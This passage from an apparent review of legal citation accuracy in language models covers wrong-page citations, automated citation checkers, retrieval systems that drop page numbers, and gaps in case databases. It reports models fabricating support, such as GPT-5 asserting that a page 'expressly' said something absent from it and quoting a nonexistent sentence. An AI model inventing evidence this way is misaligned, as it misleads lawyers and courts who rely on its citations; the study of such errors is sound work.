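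The trained model had learned to support its answers with quotations, and it continued to do so even without the statute, giving 273 quotations, of which about 227 were untraceable. With the statute, it gave 344, of which about 67 were untraceable, or roughly one for every three answers. Not all the untraceable quotations were invented, because the matching program tolerated differences in spacing and punctuation, but a single changed word could apparently make a short quotation fail.

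The 22% of reference sections that the model left out are weaker evidence of error, because another AI model chose those sections and no legal expert had finished reviewing them. The closed-book figure of 16.5% may also overstate the model's recall. In the paper's sample problem, the description of the dispute already mentions section 4(1), so a model could copy the citation from there.

The Thai results showed that larger models make better use of the legal text they are given. In the German exam test, however, even supplying nearly complete statutes raised scores by only a few points.

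### The right case and the wrong page

A genuine quotation can have the wrong page number. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models detect this error. He took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The model received the passage containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and judged whether the page supported the claim. The table gives the range across 14 model configurations.

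| Altered citation | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited nearby | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

Missing information can't explain the last row, because the model had the text of the page. In one example, a passage quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number in the citation from 364 to 371, a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and, as evidence, quoted a sentence that does not appear on page 371.

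For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, it explained that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" said something it didn't. A model can therefore fabricate the contents of a page it has just been given. The page usually concerned the same dispute or legal doctrine as the claim, and GPT-5 seems to have treated the shared topic as support.

Many of these errors could be avoided without a better model. When GPT-5 failed to notice that an exact quotation was cited to the wrong page, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of these cases. Some of the other misses may not be errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 84% to 88% of the citations they reviewed.

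Telling the models to look for the quoted words and ignore mere similarity of topic helped them catch more wrong pages, but it also raised false alarms, by amounts that varied between models. In court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of wrong pages instead of 59%, but its false alarms on correct citations rose from 12% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 52% instead of 37%, and its false alarms rose only from 4% to 5%. Verma concludes that the instruction makes models more likely to flag any citation, right or wrong, which fits Gemini's results better than Opus's.

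Even a fairly good checker leaves a lot of work. Suppose that a brief has 100 page citations and 10 are wrong. At the rates Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved on briefs, it would flag about eight of the wrong ones and 11 of the right ones, and miss two. (None of the 14 configurations used the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6, which may do better.)

#### When the checker has to find the case

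*Who Checks the Citations?* sets a harder task, in which the model must look up each case itself. The researchers inserted errors into excerpts from appeal briefs and gave models access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The Claude model and GPT-5 ran in different software, so the columns compare whole systems rather than the models alone.

| Inserted error | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Opus 4.8 |
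|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 94% |
| Name and citation from different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Inexact quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misdescribed content | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |

GPT-5 caught more partly because it flagged more. Only 41% of the text it flagged contained an error, compared with 76% for Claude. The top row probably overstates how well both models do, because the researchers made up cases by combining random numbers with the names of law reports that don't exist, while a model that invents a case usually assigns it to a real series.

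Wrong pages were hardest to catch, partly because page numbers were often unavailable. They come from the printed volumes, and free databases do not always include them. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Lawyers also make citation errors. While reviewing GPT-5's apparent false alarms, the researchers found more than ten in the original briefs, all filed before ChatGPT existed, including at least one page number that was off by one.

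### How page numbers get lost

Retrieval systems usually split documents into short passages that are easier to search and fit into a prompt. If the passage containing the second paragraph of Article 1062 doesn't include the article's heading, the model gets the rule without its number. It then has to supply the number from memory, as it would in a closed-book test.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, by Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), describes a retrieval system that answered scientists' questions about their own papers. The system was built on Mixtral, an older open model. One answer referred to page 13 of a 10-page article, and another to table 19 of a paper with four tables. The model may have made up these references because the system's instructions asked for citations that a reader could trace, but the retrieved sentences were labelled with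 the paper's title, the section heading and an identification number, and not with a page number.

The ten scientists in the second part of the study had written the papers, so they were well placed to notice such errors. Only one noticed false citation details unprompted, and that was by chance, because the errors were in the scientist's own name. When the researchers supplied a checklist, at least five others found such errors.

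Models also cite the wrong page when they have the full document. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) collected six models' answers to questions about scanned business and legal documents and looked for correct answers that cited the wrong page. An automatic check found 2,468 candidates, and a human audit confirmed 1,909 of them as errors. In some of these documents, the printed page number may differ from the page's position in the file, so a model could confuse the two.

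Qian and colleagues also built a system to repair such citations. It compares each claim with an image of the cited page. If the page doesn't support the claim, the system checks pages up to two away in either direction, then either moves the citation or deletes the claim. In a constructed test where 34% of the citations were initially correct, the system raised that share to between 87% and 90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims.

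Repairing the models' own errors was harder. The system detected at least 97% of them, but only 51% to 59% of the citations it moved ended up on the right page. In about three in ten wrong-page cases, the right page was more than two pages away, so the system would delete a claim that the document supports.

Converting a page to plain text can lose evidence as well as page numbers, such as a stamp, a signature or the contents of a table. The human audit found that 450 of the 2,468 candidates were correct citations that the automatic check had labelled as errors. The repair system rejected 44% to 49% of these when it read only the extracted text, and 5% to 12% when it was given the page image.

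### Sources that the search cannot find

Rarity remains a problem if obscure sources are missing from the collection that the system searches. Of the nearly 28,000 citations in the briefs collected for *Who Checks the Citations?*, about 10% were not in CourtListener, a free database. Most of the missing citations were to decisions identified only by a Westlaw or Lexis number. A checker that relies on CourtListener cannot distinguish these cases from invented ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the correct citations that were missing from the database, while GPT-5, which searched elsewhere more often, flagged 25%.

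Newer models can make this gap matter more by citing less famous cases. When the same researchers had ChatGPT models draft legal documents, the typical case GPT-3.5 named had over 500 citations from other sources, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o.

A source can also be missing because the search excluded that type of document. STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada that exist only in regulations or official policy. For other questions, it first filtered the statutes by keyword and missed provisions with unusual wording.

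When the database has no right answer, the result depends on whether the system reports that it found nothing. A search engine ranks whatever it has, so it can still return a near match. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It named a real case, but a different judge had written the opinion. A question about a real but obscure judge could presumably get the same kind of answer if the database lacked that judge's opinions.

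Rarity may still lead to errors even when the search finds the right text. Magesh and colleagues suggest that when a little-known exception in the retrieved text conflicts with a general rule, a model may follow the rule, which it saw far more often in training. They did not measure this effect separately.

### Coverage and location

With retrieval, a citation is correct only if the source is in the collection, the search finds the right passage, and the answer gives the passage's location correctly. The next table uses invented figures.

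| | Famous code | Obscure regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The source is in the collection | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| The search finds the right passage, if the source is there | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The answer gives the right paragraph, if the search finds it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Rarity now has most of its effect in the first row and specificity in the third, so they need different remedies. If the software stored the paragraph number with each passage and copied it into the answer, the third row might rise to 0.98 for both sources. The famous code would then reach 0.92, but the obscure regulation only 0.62, because storing paragraph numbers doesn't help when the document is missing from the collection. Fixing that would require a larger collection or a model that declines to answer when the search finds nothing.

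Web search on scholarly references gave similar results. Page numbers were much less reliable for the newest papers, although many of the errors were blank fields rather than invented details. Software can guarantee that the page-number field stays blank whenever the retrieved text has no page number.
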